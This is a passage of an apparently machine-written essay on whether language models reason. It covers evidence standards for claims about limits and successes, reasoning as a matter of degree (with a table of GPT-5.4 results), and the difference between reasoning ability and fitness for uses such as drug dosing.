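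Their answer to Block's lookup machine is better. If a detective finds Jones standing over a body with a knife, the bare possibility that Jones is innocent doesn't weaken the evidence. Likewise, the bare possibility of a mindless machine that converses perfectly doesn't make a real conversation worthless as evidence. For language models, however, recall is more than a bare possibility, because researchers have found that models do sometimes recall answers. This is like learning that Jones has a twin who was in the house. The detective then needs evidence that fits only one twin, and tests with altered or unsolved problems provide that kind of evidence about whether a model is reasoning or recalling.

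The link from goals and answers to reasoning is also weaker than the others. A chess program chooses moves that lead to checkmate, and a railway website chooses answers that fit passengers' questions. Cappelen and Dever can deny that either really has goals or understands a question, but then their argument depends mostly on the earlier claims that language models do. Their conclusion is less extreme than it sounds in one respect, because they expect models to reason badly about some things that people reason about well, and the reverse.

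### Claims about limits and claims about success

Critics often go beyond saying that a model failed and say that language models face a fundamental limit. The researcher who repeated part of the Apple study, and doubted that he could list 1,023 moves himself, set out three demands for anyone who makes such a claim:

1. Base it on a strong trend in the evidence or a theorem that applies to real systems, and not on a few toy examples.
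2. Address what models do well, such as writing code, and explain why the limit doesn't show up there and why it will matter later.
3. Explain why the limit will last despite researchers' efforts to remove it.

The Apple study does badly by this standard because it relied on four puzzles and didn't explain why a system with a fundamental reasoning problem can write working software. The standard also fits the history of the field, in which many supposed limits disappeared with the next models. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication problems wrong.

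Claims that models do reason should meet matching demands. A few impressive conversations are toy examples too, so the defender needs results from many problems that she didn't choose for their success. She should also explain why a system that reasons would fail at the things models do badly, including the software tasks that an agent fails every time. The third demand needs some adjustment, because a claim about what a model does today isn't a prediction about next year. For these claims, the success should last when critics try to break it, for example by rewording the problems or adding irrelevant facts.

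Broader claims should also require more evidence. "This model reasoned its way to this proof" needs one well-examined case. "Language models can't reason" covers every problem and every model, including future ones, so a single clear case of reasoning would refute it. "Language models reason as people do" covers nearly as much and deserves the same suspicion.

### Reasoning more and reasoning less

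People use both general reasoning and pattern matching, though arguments about a system's limits often assume that it must do one or the other. People often start by memorizing a few cases, move on to rough rules of thumb, and only later find a rule that works generally. A chess player may calculate one line move by move and dismiss another because it looks wrong.

The ability to reason comes in degrees, like the ability to swim. Some people can't swim at all, and those who can differ in how far they can go and in what conditions. A single step of reasoning may be all or nothing, since either the premises led to the conclusion or they didn't. Even then, it can be unclear whether they did, as when Haiku reached "Austin" by way of Texas and by direct association at the same time.

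Models also can't be ranked on a single scale of reasoning ability. One may handle longer arguments while another handles unfamiliar wording better, so which one reasons better depends on the task. "Model X cannot reason" is therefore a poor summary of almost any experiment. A more useful claim states the conditions under which the model succeeds or fails. Jiang and Zhai's results for GPT-5.4, on problems about the order of people in a line, can serve as an example.

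| What to state | GPT-5.4 in this test |
|---|---|
| Domain | Working out who is in front of whom |
| Size | 4 to 1,024 people, and 2,048 people |
| Wording | Original sentences, and a version with some of them turned round |
| Success rate | Up to 1,024 people: 99.9% original, 99.4% reworded. With 2,048: 94% and 65% |
| Tools and other help | Room to write out its steps, at high effort |
| Self-correction | Unknown, since the scores count only final answers |

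When GPT-5.4 can write out its steps, it almost always gets the order right for up to 1,024 people in either wording, but it often fails on reworded problems with 2,048. Critics and defenders of the idea that the model reasons could both accept this claim. A user can also learn from it what to check, which they can't learn from "cannot reason".

The prompt's wording deserves its own line because small changes to it can greatly affect the answer. Cappelen and Dever describe the puzzle of a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them. When they made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the usual solution with several crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. A claim about its reasoning needs to account for both results, because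 ChatGPT could solve the changed puzzle but was easily misled by its resemblance to the familiar one.

Conditions on an ability can also become too narrow. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank robber whose safecracker fails to open a safe. If the safecracker can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, it makes sense to describe his ability that way and choose banks without biometric locks. If his failures follow no pattern, it is better to say that he can crack safes but sometimes fails. Calling him "able to open these safes but not those" would fit every result so far but would not help plan the next robbery. A claim about a model should likewise be narrowed if the model repeatedly fails on one kind of problem, but scattered failures should be reported as a success rate.

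Even if reasoning comes in degrees, a pocket calculator need not reason a little, because a scale can have a starting point. A stone isn't a weak swimmer, because it does nothing that counts as swimming. Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "lower bounds" for the minimal conditions for having a mental state at all. A plausible lower bound for reasoning is that the system can use the information in a problem to choose between ways of approaching it, in more than one kind of problem. A calculator doesn't meet this condition, because the keys pressed determine the operation.

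Some programs are hard to classify. A theorem prover chooses between steps, but only within logic, so a person could reasonably say that it reasons a little about logic or that it doesn't reason at all. Borderline cases like this are normal for everyday words and only matter when someone needs an exact boundary. Accuracy can't measure how much a system reasons, because by that measure a calculator would reason more than any mathematician.

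### Reasoning and reliability

Whether a system reasons and whether it is good enough for a job are separate questions. A model that suggests causes for a software fault and is right 40% of the time is useful to a programmer who can test each suggestion in a minute. A model that calculates drug doses and is right 99% of the time would still get about 20 wrong a day in a hospital that gives 2,000 doses daily, so nobody should use it without a check. The dose model is more accurate but less fit for its job, whether or not either model reasons.

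Whether to use a system depends on how often it is wrong on the actual work, how much harm a mistake does, and whether someone will catch it in time. Marcus's demand that machines do better than people applies to this decision, as does a stricter burden of proof. A hospital should require evidence that the system is safe before relying on it, even if the evidence that it reasons is excellent. For routine prescriptions, a simple table of doses may be the better choice, even though it doesn't reason at all.

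Knowing how a system gets its answers does help when the work changes. The table has no entry for a new drug, but a model that reasons about body weight and kidney function might get the dose right. It might also give a wrong dose and explain it convincingly. The hospital would have to test the model on new drugs to find out, and the results would apply only to similar cases.
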